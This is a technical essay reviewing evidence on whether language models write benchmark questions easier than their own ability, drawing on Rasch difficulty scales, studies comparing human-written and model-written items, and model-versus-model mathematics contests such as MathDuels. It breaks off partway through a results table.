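# Why language models write test items within their own competence

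## What it means for an item to lie within its author's competence

A benchmark is a set of test questions with recorded answers that developers use to compare language models. People wrote the early benchmarks by hand. Language models now write many of the questions, because a model can write thousands cheaply and produce new ones when the old set leaks into training data. But a model tends to write questions it can already answer. When asked for harder ones, it often writes questions that are long and tedious, ambiguous, or paired with a wrong answer.

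An item is a test question together with its key, the answer recorded as correct. The model that wrote the item is its author model, and a model that attempts it without seeing the key is a solver.

Test builders want hard items because an item that every solver gets right gives no information about which solver is stronger. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a materials-science benchmark, but differ by 18.7 points on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder set of problems in the same field. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this effect with a saturation index, which approaches 1 as the gaps among top models shrink to the size of measurement noise. LiveBench, a widely used benchmark, scored 0.99. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts 29 of that study's 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation. Replacement benchmarks also lose their difficulty quickly. According to OpenAI's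 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How a model writes an item, and where the key comes from

In the simplest setup, a person gives the model a description of the test and asks it to write a question. The direct prompt in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) calls the model "a knowledgeable benchmark creator" and describes the task. Other setups add steps. In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) first had each model write its own prompt for a problem in a given field of mathematics. They then gave that prompt to the same model, which returned a problem with a single expression as its answer. Finally, they had the model rework the problem into a harder variant. In *ASK-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues (2026) tell the model to draft a question privately,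 solve it in full, and draft another if the answer is ambiguous or depends on an unstated assumption.

The key usually comes from the author's own solution. Most work on synthetic training data writes the problem first and obtains the solution afterwards, as Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, point out. When the author model also supplies that solution, the key is only as good as one attempt by the author. (Pratt and colleagues are an exception: a separate model solves the final question three times, and the item counts only if its three answers agree.)

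This requires judging the question and the key separately. An item is valid if its question is well posed and has one determinate answer, even if the key is wrong. In MathDuels, the model Kimi K2.5 asked for the number of subsets of {1, …, 12} in which no two members differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. On a clock face, this means that no two chosen numbers are one or two hours apart. The answer is 98, but Kimi's key was 199, so the item is valid but wrongly keyed. A verifier, a model that checks items and keys, replaced the key, and most solvers' answers were correct under the new one.

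Other items have no determinate answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe one that a human expert wrote for the benchmark CritPt. Solvers must find the ground-state energy of a standard quantum model, but the item doesn't state the energy formula. Two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a solver can do the physics correctly and still get an answer that doesn't match the key. From here on, a broken item is either an ill-posed question or a valid question with a wrong key.

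### Difficulty as a solve rate

Difficulty depends on both the item and the group of solvers. The simplest measure is the solve rate, the share of attempts or solvers that give the correct answer. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write whole benchmarks and computed the solve rate as the average correctness over a fixed panel of models. Pratt and colleagues use two named solvers to set both an upper and a lower limit on difficulty, so an item has the right difficulty if exactly one of them answers it correctly.

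Calling an item "hard" requires naming the group it is hard for, because the same item can be hard for one group and trivial for another. Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to predict the difficulty levels of items in a large reading and writing test. The actual levels came from real test data, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate the items as easier than they were. Without a named group, "hard" could mean hard for schoolchildren, for a small model or for the author itself.

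Solve rate also differs from several things that look like difficulty, such as length. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models generally do worse on mathematics problems as the problem and its solution grow longer. It is unclear whether length itself makes problems harder or only accompanies mathematical complexity, but *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points towards the latter. It generated hypotheses about what makes questions hard and tested how well they accounted for measured difficulty. Most of them concerned what the solver has to do, such as deriving a rate instead of applying a given one, or setting up an equation instead of doing sums in sequence. Surface features such as question length played a smaller part.

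Technical vocabulary is an even worse guide to difficulty. Two of the problems GPT-5.2 wrote for MathDuels show this. One is a notation-heavy, graduate-level topology problem about a mapping torus and its second homotopy group. The other asks how many ways there are to color the corners of a regular 12-gon with three colors, subject to a few counting rules and ignoring rotations and reflections. The topology problem had a solve rate of 17 out of 19, and the coloring problem 11 out of 19. Xu and colleagues argue that the topology problem was easier because the route is fairly direct once a solver recognizes the topological machinery, while the coloring problem contains no hint of the structure a solver must find before counting anything.

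The amount of calculation an item requires is a third lookalike. If it were the main source of difficulty, being able to run code should help a solver a lot. On the hardest version of the MathDuels items, code execution cut the error rate only from 25.0% to 21.1%. The items' authors could not run code, and authors who could might in principle write items that require heavier calculation, but error rates stayed about the same when the researchers let authors run code.

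However, a low solve rate alone is not enough. Pratt and colleagues give the example of guessing a number between one and a million, which nearly every solver will fail regardless of skill.

### One scale for solvers and items

A raw solve rate depends on who happened to take the test. The Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, gets round this by giving each solver an ability s and each item a difficulty d on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

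P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(s − d))

When s equals d, the chance is one half. Fitting the model means choosing the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

This scale's natural unit, the logit, is hard to read, so Xu and colleagues convert it to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying by 400/ln 10, about 173.7. They fix one reference model at 1,500 points, because only differences have meaning. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If an item is rated 1,600, a solver rated 2,000 is 400 points above it, or 2.30 logits, and answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.30), about 91%. A solver rated 1,600 has a 50% chance, and one rated 1,200 about 9%. The expected solve rate for these three solvers is 50%, but it would be 91% on the same item if all three were rated 2,000.

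The formula also shows why builders want items near the frontier. Under the Rasch model, the information that one answer gives about a solver's ability is P × (1 − P). It peaks at 0.25 when ability and difficulty match and falls to about 0.08 when the solver is 400 points above or below the item. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses the same idea in its account of benchmark validity, where an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to their capability.

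A valid item lies within its author's competence if d is below the author's s, so that a fresh copy of the author, seeing the question without the key or the drafting notes, would answer it correctly more often than not. Otherwise, the item lies above the author's ability. One can measure this directly by asking the author the question many times, or indirectly by estimating the author's ability from other models' items. The indirect method is rougher because a single ability figure averages over topics, and an author may write in the field where it is strongest.

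### Three different claims

Discussions of model-written items tend to mix up a claim about averages, a claim about rarity and a claim about impossibility.

The average claim is that a model's valid items have a mean difficulty below the model's ability. One very hard item does not refute it. A representative batch of valid items would count against it if their mean difficulty equaled or exceeded the model's ability, so that fresh copies of the model failed roughly half of the batch or more.

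The rarity claim is that few valid items lie above the author's ability. This does not follow from the average claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difficulty of an author's items follows a bell curve centered 200 Elo points below its ability, with a standard deviation of 200 points. About 16% of the items would still lie above its ability. Whether 16% is rare depends partly on what the items are for, so anyone who makes the claim ought to name a threshold. The claim would be weakened if an author's share of items above its ability exceeded that threshold in batch after batch, once checkers had removed the broken items. It also matters whether the percentage covers everything the model wrote or only the items that passed a filter.

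The impossibility claim is that a model cannot write a valid item above its own ability. A single confirmed case would refute it. Few people state the claim this strongly, but some papers make similar ones. Patel and colleagues argue that if a model writes a problem and then supplies the solution, the problem is "inherently solvable by that LLM". Pratt and colleagues conclude that standard automated benchmarks can evaluate only models weaker than the one that generated them. Both arguments concern a method in which the model writes the question first and then takes the answer key from its own solution, and both groups use them to motivate a different method. Patel and colleagues start from a known answer and hide parts of the solution in the surrounding text.

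Even when an author works in the usual way, a correct key shows only that it solved the item once. An author that solves a problem in one attempt out of five will sometimes record the right key, and a fresh copy will then fail the item four times in five. Kimi wrote a valid subset problem and miscounted the answer, but that single error may be a slip, and only repeated failure would show that the problem was above Kimi's ability.

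### Hard or broken

Evidence against the rarity and impossibility claims has to come from items that the author fails, and broken items are concentrated among these. A wrong answer is scored the same whether the item is too hard for the solver or is broken, meaning that no amount of skill leads reliably to the keyed answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Of 100 items, 10 are broken, and a strong solver fails 5% of the valid items and 80% of the broken ones.

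| | Items | Failure rate | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| Broken | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 12.5% | 12.5 |

Of the 12.5 failed items, 8 (64%) are broken, although only 10% of the whole set is broken. In general, the broken share of failures equals the broken share of all items, times the solver's failure rate on broken items, divided by its failure rate on all items: 0.10 × 0.80 / 0.125 = 0.64. This share rises as solvers improve. If a better solver fails only 1% of the valid items but still fails 80% of the broken ones, about 90% of its failures are broken items.

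Measured cases resemble the invented one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) states the general formula and tests it on 50,000 labeled photographs that people had checked again. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the photographs that all 66 image classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% of the labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels rose steadily as Guo required more classifiers to fail.

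The same thing happens in language-model benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In 86 cases the question or its key was defective, in 4 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 8 the model was wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 programming tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. People produced the questions or source material in both cases, so broken items are not unique to model authors. Flaws can also make an item too easy to pass. The faults that OpenAI lists for SWE-Bench Pro include tests so thin that an incomplete solution passes.

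Fitting a Rasch model or a related model does not remove the problem, because writing flaws affect the estimated difficulty. *BenchMarker* (2026) estimated difficulties for multiple-choice items and found higher values for badly written ones. In the AQUA dataset, the average difficulty was 0.24 for items with two or more writing flaws and −0.25 for the rest.

A better clue is discrimination, the degree to which solvers who do well on the rest of the test also do well on the item. Valid hard items should have it, while a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question tends to remove it. Zheng and colleagues found that author models with more broken items also wrote less discriminating ones (a correlation of about −0.62), and they suspect that many sets that look hard are hard because their items are ambiguous or invalid. The correlation is based on only six author models, so it is suggestive at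 best.

Experts, a program or an independent model must check the failed items one by one. Keeping only the items that the author answers consistently avoids this work, but it discards any valid items the author could not solve along with many broken ones.

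## Model-written and human-written items compared on the same specification

One way to test whether a model writes easy items is to give it the same texts and instructions that people have already used to write items, then compare the results. If the model's items are easier, the subject and format cannot explain the gap. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) made this comparison in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, using two reading tests that people had written, CondaQA and DROP.

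### Two reading tests, written again by GPT-4 Turbo

Both tests ask about passages from Wikipedia. A CondaQA question must depend on an implication of a negated statement. For example, one passage states that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and a human writer asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee. A DROP question requires counting, comparing or doing arithmetic with details in the passage. Both tests also include small edits to the passage or the question. Most edits change the answer, so a solver that got the original right through a shortcut tends to fail the edited version. The tests therefore also measure consistency, which is how often a solver answers every version of a question correctly.

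The researchers first gave GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model available at the time, the instructions written for human crowd workers. One of them checked 16 outputs for each promising prompt. At most 4 of 16 CondaQA questions followed the guidelines, and 10 of 16 DROP questions did. Prompts written from scratch raised the CondaQA figure to 6 of 16 but lowered the DROP figure to 4 of 16. The new CondaQA prompt told the model to find what the passage negates, undo the negation and work out what would change.

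Filtering helped much more. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions per passage, separate model calls checked each one, and the researchers kept the first that passed every check. The CondaQA checks rejected questions that missed the negation, asked for a stated fact or just repeated the negated statement. The DROP checks rejected questions that were too simple, combined several questions or needed outside knowledge. Adding examples of nine kinds of numerical reasoning to the DROP prompt raised validity from 44% to 75%, but a similar addition to the CondaQA prompt lowered it from 81% to 37.5%.

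In larger samples, one researcher judged 72.8% of 114 generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of 115 generated DROP questions to be valid, meaning that they followed the test's guidelines. Validity for the edits ranged from 65.0% for DROP's compositional edits, which add a reasoning step to a question, to 98.2% for CondaQA's affirmative edits, which remove the negation. Other readers judged a smaller sample of CondaQA questions more strictly. They accepted 64.5% of the generated questions, compared with the researcher's 77.4%, but only 58.1% of the human-written ones.

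Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students to choose between human-written and generated versions. The generated version won more often than it lost in five of the six categories, mostly by narrow margins and with many ties. The exception was DROP's compositional edits, where the human version won 34.4% of comparisons and the generated version won 18.8%. Gill and colleagues think the readers liked the generated edits because they were simpler and stuck closely to the definitions, while human writers interpreted the rules more freely and sometimes added flourishes.

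The researchers then tested difficulty. They kept only the generated items that one of them had found valid, and had three crowd workers answer each one. If at least two of the three agreed, the item stayed in and their answer became the key. Five models then answered the human-written and generated sets. The DROP scores below are token F1, which measures word overlap between the response and the key, with a maximum of 100.

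| Solver | CondaQA accuracy, human-written | CondaQA accuracy, generated | DROP F1, human-written | DROP F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every solver scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. Gill and colleagues report one exception, which is Llama's consistency on CondaQA. Llama answered a question correctly across all four versions of the passage 51.2% of the time on the human set and 36.4% on the generated one. GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen also scored slightly lower on the generated questions on some of the CondaQA consistency measures.

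A pair of DROP questions about the same football report suggests where the difference comes from. The human writer asked, "How many more yards was the last touchdown than the first?" Answering this requires putting the touchdowns in order, finding two distances and subtracting. GPT-4 Turbo's question was how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, and the passage describes one of them as "his second of the game". The pattern doesn't hold for every pair. For another game, the human question asked only for the longest field goal, while the model's required subtracting one field goal's distance from another's.

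The order of the solvers changed too. GPT-4o came last on the human CondaQA questions and first on the generated ones, and Gill and colleagues conclude that generated sets can't yet replace human ones, even for ranking models. This finding is less certain than the one about difficulty. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order by F1 on both sets. On CondaQA, when the researchers put each passage and question in a separate chat, GPT-4o came second on the human set, and Qwen rose from last to first instead. This comparison used only 59 generated questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, and some change in the order is to be expected.

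### What the matching controls for

The gap can't come from the model picking easier texts, because the passages are the same, or from the model writing wrong answer keys, because people supplied the keys. The rules differed slightly for DROP, however. Its original writers had to produce questions that BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension model, could not answer. Gill and colleagues left this requirement out, so only the human-written questions had passed this difficulty screen.

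The human DROP sample was also unusually hard. It contained only questions for which a human compositional edit existed, and GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it, against 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set. GPT-4o scored 84.8 on the generated questions, so GPT-4 Turbo's questions were about as hard for it as typical DROP questions. Gill and colleagues checked whether a high share of numerical answers made the human sample hard, but the share was even higher in the generated set. They did not find the CondaQA sample unusually hard, so its 7-point gap is the better estimate, though it is smaller.

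The filters may also have made the generated sets easier. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests in which a model must choose the acceptable sentence from two nearly identical ones. They had language models check the pairs, and people supported the labels of some pairs the checkers flagged. Ten other models scored 18.9 points lower on these than on the pairs the checkers accepted, so filtering removed good items that were hard for models. The checks on CondaQA and DROP concerned the guidelines rather than the answers, so the effect there could well be smaller. The crowd workers' agreement rule could also have removed some hard but sound questions from the generated sets.

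Gill and colleagues also suggest that their prompts, which split the writing into small steps, may have made the questions more valid but easier. They tuned every prompt for validity and none for difficulty. The result therefore applies to models asked for questions that follow the rules, which is how many people use them, but it doesn't measure how hard a model's questions could get.

The result also comes from a single author model from April 2024, and most of the solvers were other models. Only GPT-4 Turbo's own row in the table is direct evidence about whether its questions were within its competence. The model answered 79.7% of its own CondaQA questions correctly, so on average they were well within its ability, as the average claim predicts. But it also answered 76.7% of the human-written questions correctly, so a human-written set can be well within a model's ability too. A model-written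 set can also be easier than a human-written one without being far below its author's ability.

Results seem to depend a good deal on which model writes the questions. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) compared solvers' scores on human-written questions with their scores on questions written by various models. GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every solver scored near 100%, and these scores correlated only weakly (0.276) with those on the human questions. Yet *SHELF* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that model-written benchmarks can reproduce the rankings from human ones if they draw on real documents.

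### Exams that people sat

Teachers have a practical reason to compare model-written questions with their own, and they can give both to students, but until recently few did. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on health education up to November 2024 and found 15 eligible studies. Only three both included human-written questions and gave the questions to students.

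The cleanest recent comparison is a Bonn study, *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 145 second-year medical students 40 questions in a single session. GPT-4o had written 20 of them and a faculty member the other 20, on the same 20 neurophysiology topics. A specialist checked the model's questions for accuracy but not difficulty, and changed none.

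Law, So and colleagues' 2025 Hong Kong study, *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, compared 100 questions written by GPT-4o with 100 written by a panel of 26 experts for an emergency medicine entrance examination. The model received the same sample questions and writing guides as the experts, and both sets of questions were reviewed and revised. The same 24 doctors answered both sets.

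*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, but its model-written and human-written items were less closely matched. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote exams tailored to 71 American college classes, and 1,208 students took them. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered questions from a practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardized test for high-school students taking college-level courses.

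Two smaller comparisons, *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* and *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, found little or no difference. The table gives the average share of correct answers in all five comparisons.

| Test | Model-written items | Human-written items |
|---|---|---|
| Neurophysiology, Bonn | 77% | 48% |
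| Emergency medicine, Hong Kong | 78% | 69% |
| College courses, United States | 60% | 39% |
| Single-best-answer questions | 70% | 64% |
| Anesthesiology | 79% | 81% |

The difficulty gap in the Bonn study is very large, although the model's questions separated stronger from weaker students about as well as the faculty member's did (average discrimination 0.29 against 0.30). Laupichler and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that GPT-4o's questions tended to stay within one topic, while the faculty member's connected topics. They also suspect that their broad list of topics led to general questions, and that the prompt may have produced questions that test recognition rather than application. An earlier study by the same team, with the older ChatGPT 3.5, found no significant difference in difficulty.

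The Hong Kong reviewers saw a similar contrast in what the questions demanded. They classed 84 of GPT-4o's questions as tests of remembering or understanding, compared with 56 of the experts'. They also judged 14 of the model's questions to be at the wrong level for the exam, but only 1 of the experts'. The reviewers knew which questions were which, so their opinions deserve some caution, but the doctors' scores don't depend on those opinions. The doctors did better on GPT-4o's questions, even though they answered them in a mock exam three weeks before the real one. The extra study time before the real exam should, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

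Isley and colleagues noticed that o3-mini's draft questions seemed easy, so they used the 10 that the model rated hardest from each batch of 20. The resulting exams were still easier than the AP questions. All students took a pre-test, which let the researchers place both sets on one scale, measured in standard deviations of student ability. The average difficulty was −0.45 for the model's questions and 0.35 for the AP questions. However, the researchers didn't assign classes at random, the AP questions covered only statistics, and the researchers had favored hard ones when choosing them. They had also told o3-mini to aim for an average score of about 50%. The model missed that target by 10 percentage points, about half the gap between its questions and the AP set.

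The two smaller studies limit how far one can generalize. The 6-point difference on the single-best-answer questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.176). In the anesthesiology test, the 15 model-written questions were very slightly harder than the 14 written by faculty. A customized GPT wrote its questions using lecture slides and earlier exam questions, which may have helped it match the faculty's level. Neither set separated strong from weak students well, and a test of this size could easily miss a moderate gap.

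All these figures measure difficulty for people, and what is hard for a student need not be hard for a model. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found that on Japanese quiz questions, models had more trouble, relative to people, with numerical answers and with answers that had no Wikipedia entry. In medicine, questions that are hard for students are probably easier for models. Law and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4o scored 90–100% on some licensing tests, so it might find both the 77% set and the 48% set in Bonn easy. If so, the gap between the sets arose because GPT-4o set its questions at a lower level than the faculty member did, and has little to do with the limits of its own ability. For the American exams, o3-mini acted as judge and removed any question whose answer key it disputed, which would tend to remove questions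 that it could not answer reliably.

### High ratings and easy items

Researchers can also compare items by having people or models rate them instead of answering them. These ratings often favor the model-written items. In Riehm and colleagues' review, expert raters found GPT-4's questions about as relevant and clear as human-written ones, although the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low.

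An early study of German reading tests shows that questions can be rated well and still be easy. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, had GPT-4 and Llama 2 write multiple-choice questions about simplified news articles for language learners. Six native speakers guessed the answers without seeing the article, then answered again with it. Both models also took the test both ways. The human-written questions were the hardest to guess for the native speakers and for each model. Many of the guessable questions were about well-known events, so a reader could answer them from general knowledge. The human writers more often asked what the text was about or what it said on a point, which is hard to guess when several options are plausible.

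The native speakers nevertheless gave GPT-4's questions the most "perfect" ratings, 84 out of 180. They tended to give higher ratings to questions that people could answer more reliably after reading the text, but their ratings had no clear relation to how easily people could guess the answers. The models were early ones, and GPT-4's questions were not much worse than the human-written ones overall. Seeing the article raised the human test takers' accuracy by 26 percentage points on GPT-4's questions and 29 on the human-written ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

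*CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest ratings in favor of model-written problems. The researchers built a training set of 9,225 problems in mathematics, science and other subjects. GPT-5 wrote the problems, with instructions to pitch them at PhD level or above. To check their quality, the researchers drew 100 mathematics and 100 physics problems from this set and the same number from Humanity's Last Exam, and had Gemini 3 Pro write another 200 on the same topics as the GPT-5 problems. They showed a judge model one problem from each source, unlabeled and in shuffled order. The judge ranked the three for overall quality, with 3 points for the best and 1 for the worst.

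| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the human-written problem last in at least 86% of the sets. Judges from two companies agreed, which makes a simple preference for their own company's style less likely. But o4-mini had already filtered GPT-5's problems and passed every one that reached the ranking, while the problems from Humanity's Last Exam had not been filtered this way. Some of them may also be faulty and deserve their low rank, since Ansari and colleagues found many faulty physics questions among those that a strong model always failed.

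The judges ranked the problems on clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning. A clear, well-posed problem can still be easy, and clear wording often makes a problem easier. A judge can also call a problem's reasoning deep without solving the problem, and models are unreliable when asked to estimate difficulty directly. Solve rates measure difficulty more directly because they come from actual attempts.

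Zhu and colleagues did measure a solve rate for one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the result reverses the ranking. The model solved 37.5% of the CHIMERA problems but 7.3% of the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The fivefold ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in difficulty, because the two sets cover different mixes of subjects and faulty questions probably lower the Humanity's Last Exam figure.

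CHIMERA is still a fair counterexample to the idea that model-written problems are always easy. The same Qwen model scored between 76% and about 88% on four other synthetic training sets, so GPT-5 wrote problems much harder for Qwen than the usual synthetic ones. But the Qwen model has only 4 billion parameters and is far weaker than GPT-5, so its failures don't show whether the problems were hard for GPT-5. GPT-5 checked each problem after writing it, but the prompt included the answer, and approving an answer is easier than finding it.

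## Contests in which models set mathematics problems for one another

A contest between models of similar strength gives better evidence about an author's competence than the failures of a much weaker solver do. Each model writes problems for the others and solves theirs, so researchers can measure its solving ability and the difficulty of its problems on the same scale.

*ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) included an early contest of this kind, a mathematics quiz, in a set of games between models. Leading models of the time could answer questions but struggled in games where they had to create new and challenging ones. A year later, Xu and colleagues examined this difficulty in much more detail with MathDuels. It imitates a duel of 1535 in which the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved every problem he was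 given, and Fior solved none.

### How MathDuels works

The contest has 19 entrants from 15 models, because four models entered twice, at high and low reasoning effort. Each entrant writes 30 problems, five in each of six fields of mathematics, following the three steps described earlier (it writes its own prompt, then a problem, then a harder variant). The instructions describe a competition and call for difficult problems, but the model chooses the content and strategy.

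Every other entrant attempts the problem, and a program checks whether each answer is equivalent to the key. If any answer fails, the verifier (GPT-5.4 at high effort) reads the question, the key and the solvers' answers and reasoning. It drops the problem if the question has no single well-defined answer. Otherwise it picks the correct answer, which replaces the key if the author got it wrong.

A Rasch model then jointly estimates every solver's ability and every problem's difficulty from 10,062 attempts. An entrant's author rating is the average difficulty of its valid problems, but Xu and colleagues cap the credit for a problem with a wrong answer key at the average difficulty of the author's correctly keyed problems. If those average 1,300 points, a wrongly keyed problem with a difficulty of 1,800 counts as 1,300. The cap is meant to stop authors from gaining by writing hard problems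 and guessing the answers.

The verifier also competes in the contest and is the best solver. It is least reliable on the hardest problems, where its judgment matters most. Xu and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3.1 Pro to recheck 414 problems. The two verifiers made the same decision to keep or drop a problem 97.5% of the time, and chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They disagreed about the answers to two problems, and each was wrong once. The results probably don't depend much on the choice of verifier, although both models could miss the same errors.

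### Strong and weak authors

The verifier excluded 11 of the 570 problems, about 2%. Even after a stage devoted to making problems harder, 39% of the remaining 559 were too easy to separate any of the solvers, because all the other entrants solved them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort wrote the hardest problems, and the other entrants solved 62.9% of them on average. One is about groups, which are sets with a rule for combining their elements, such as the symmetries of a shape. The task is to count the different groups of 2,024 elements in which every element of odd order belongs to the commutator subgroup, a part of the group that reflects how much the order of combination matters. No standard formula covers this condition, so a solver has to work out how it restricts the group's structure and then count the possibilities. The answer is 15, and eight solvers got it right.

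Grok 4.20 at high effort has the lowest author rating. One of its problems starts from a 91st root of unity, a complex number whose 91st power is 1. It asks for the degree, a measure of size, of a number system built from two expressions in that root. Standard formulas give degrees of 3 and 6 for the two parts, and their product, 18, is the answer. Every solver got it right. Xu and colleagues found that weak authors tend to write textbook exercises like this one, while strong authors impose conditions that force the solver to find a method first. Yet Grok 4.20 ranks seventh of the 19 as a solver, so a lack of mathematical skill is unlikely to be the main reason its problems are easy.

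(The paper gives these solve rates out of 19, although only 18 entrants could have attempted another model's problem. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Xu and colleagues also argue that new models write problems that the best earlier models fail to solve. They compared the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort, with the other 17. At least one of the three best earlier solvers failed on 27.6% of the newcomers' problems, compared with 8.0% of the others' problems. The newcomers' higher rate is consistent with the author ratings, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the paper bases the newcomers' rate on 275 problems, when two entrants with 30 problems each could have written only 60.

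### How far the problems fall below their authors' ability

We can use the ratings to calculate how likely a model is to solve a problem as hard as the average one it writes. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a solver rating of 2,214 and an author rating of 1,624, a gap of 590 points. By the Rasch formula, its chance of solving such a problem is 1/(1 + 10^(−590/400)), or about 97%. The last two columns below come from this calculation, which Xu and colleagues don't make.

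| Entrant | Solver rating | Author rating | Gap | Chance of solving its own average-difficulty problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2,214 | 1,624 | 590 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2,268 | 1,473 | 795 | 99% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2,047 | 1,427 | 620 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 2,043 | 1,307 | 736 | 99% |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1,950 | 1,020 | 930 | over 99% |
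| Grok 4.1 Fast, high effort | 1,500 | 1,169 | 331 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1,264 | 1,226 | 38 | 55% |

All 19 entrants have a higher rating as solvers than as authors, as expected if models on average write problems within their own ability. For 17 of them, the chance that the solver rating is truly higher is about 94% or more. Gemini 3 Flash at low effort, the weakest solver in the contest, comes closest to being an exception. Its gap of 38 points is too small to show whether its problems fall above or below its ability.

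These percentages are less precise than they look. When every solver gets a problem right, the data show that it is easy but not how easy. Without a penalty on extreme values, the fitted difficulty would keep falling without limit, so the estimate depends on how strong the penalty is. Suppose that 18 of an author's 30 problems have an average difficulty of 1,700 points and every solver gets the other 12 right. If the penalty puts those 12 at 1,000, the author rating is 1,420, but if a weaker penalty puts them at 600, the rating is 1,260.

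The other 18 entrants solved 62.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems, although their average solver rating is about 1,830, nearly 400 points below Gemini's. Gemini would presumably solve more, so its problems are on average within its ability, however one treats the easiest ones.

The chance of solving a problem of average difficulty also differs from the average chance over all the problems. Suppose an author rated 2,200 writes 24 problems rated 1,400 and 6 rated 2,400. The average difficulty is 1,600, and the author would have a 97% chance of solving a problem at that level. But it has a 99% chance on each easy problem and only 24% on each hard one, so it would solve about 84% of the set. A fifth of its problems would also be above its ability. The ratings therefore support the claim about average difficulty, but they don't settle whether authors rarely write problems above their own ability.

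A problem would lie above Gemini's ability on the Rasch scale only if about two or fewer of the other 18 entrants solved it. Eight entrants solved the group problem, which puts its difficulty near 1,900 and would give Gemini a roughly 85% chance of solving it.

The cap also lowers the author ratings. It affects only problems that the verifier judged valid and the author answered wrongly, which are the ones most likely to be too hard for the author. The cap is sensible for ranking authors, but it makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is.

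### Authors that sat their own puzzles

MathDuels never gives an author its own problems to solve, so the percentages remain predictions. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) tested authors directly, using programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short program that accepts or rejects an input, and the solver has to find an input that it accepts. Most of the puzzles involve mathematics or cryptography rather than software engineering. The author must supply a sample solution, which a computer checks by running the program. If the program accepts it, the puzzle has a solution, so no verifier has to judge whether the puzzle is valid.

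The contest had 18 entrants, some newer than those in MathDuels, and they proposed 12,852 puzzles in 918 duels. Opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles. Another 28.2% had a wrong sample solution, and the remaining 16.3% were valid but the opponent failed to solve them. Henniger and Poesia then gave each entrant its own valid puzzles again, without its notes. The table shows some of the entrants, and its first three columns cover only valid puzzles.

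| Entrant | Its puzzles, solved by opponents | Its puzzles, solved by itself | Others' puzzles, solved by it | Wrong sample solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.7% | 82.8% | 98.9% | 6.2% |
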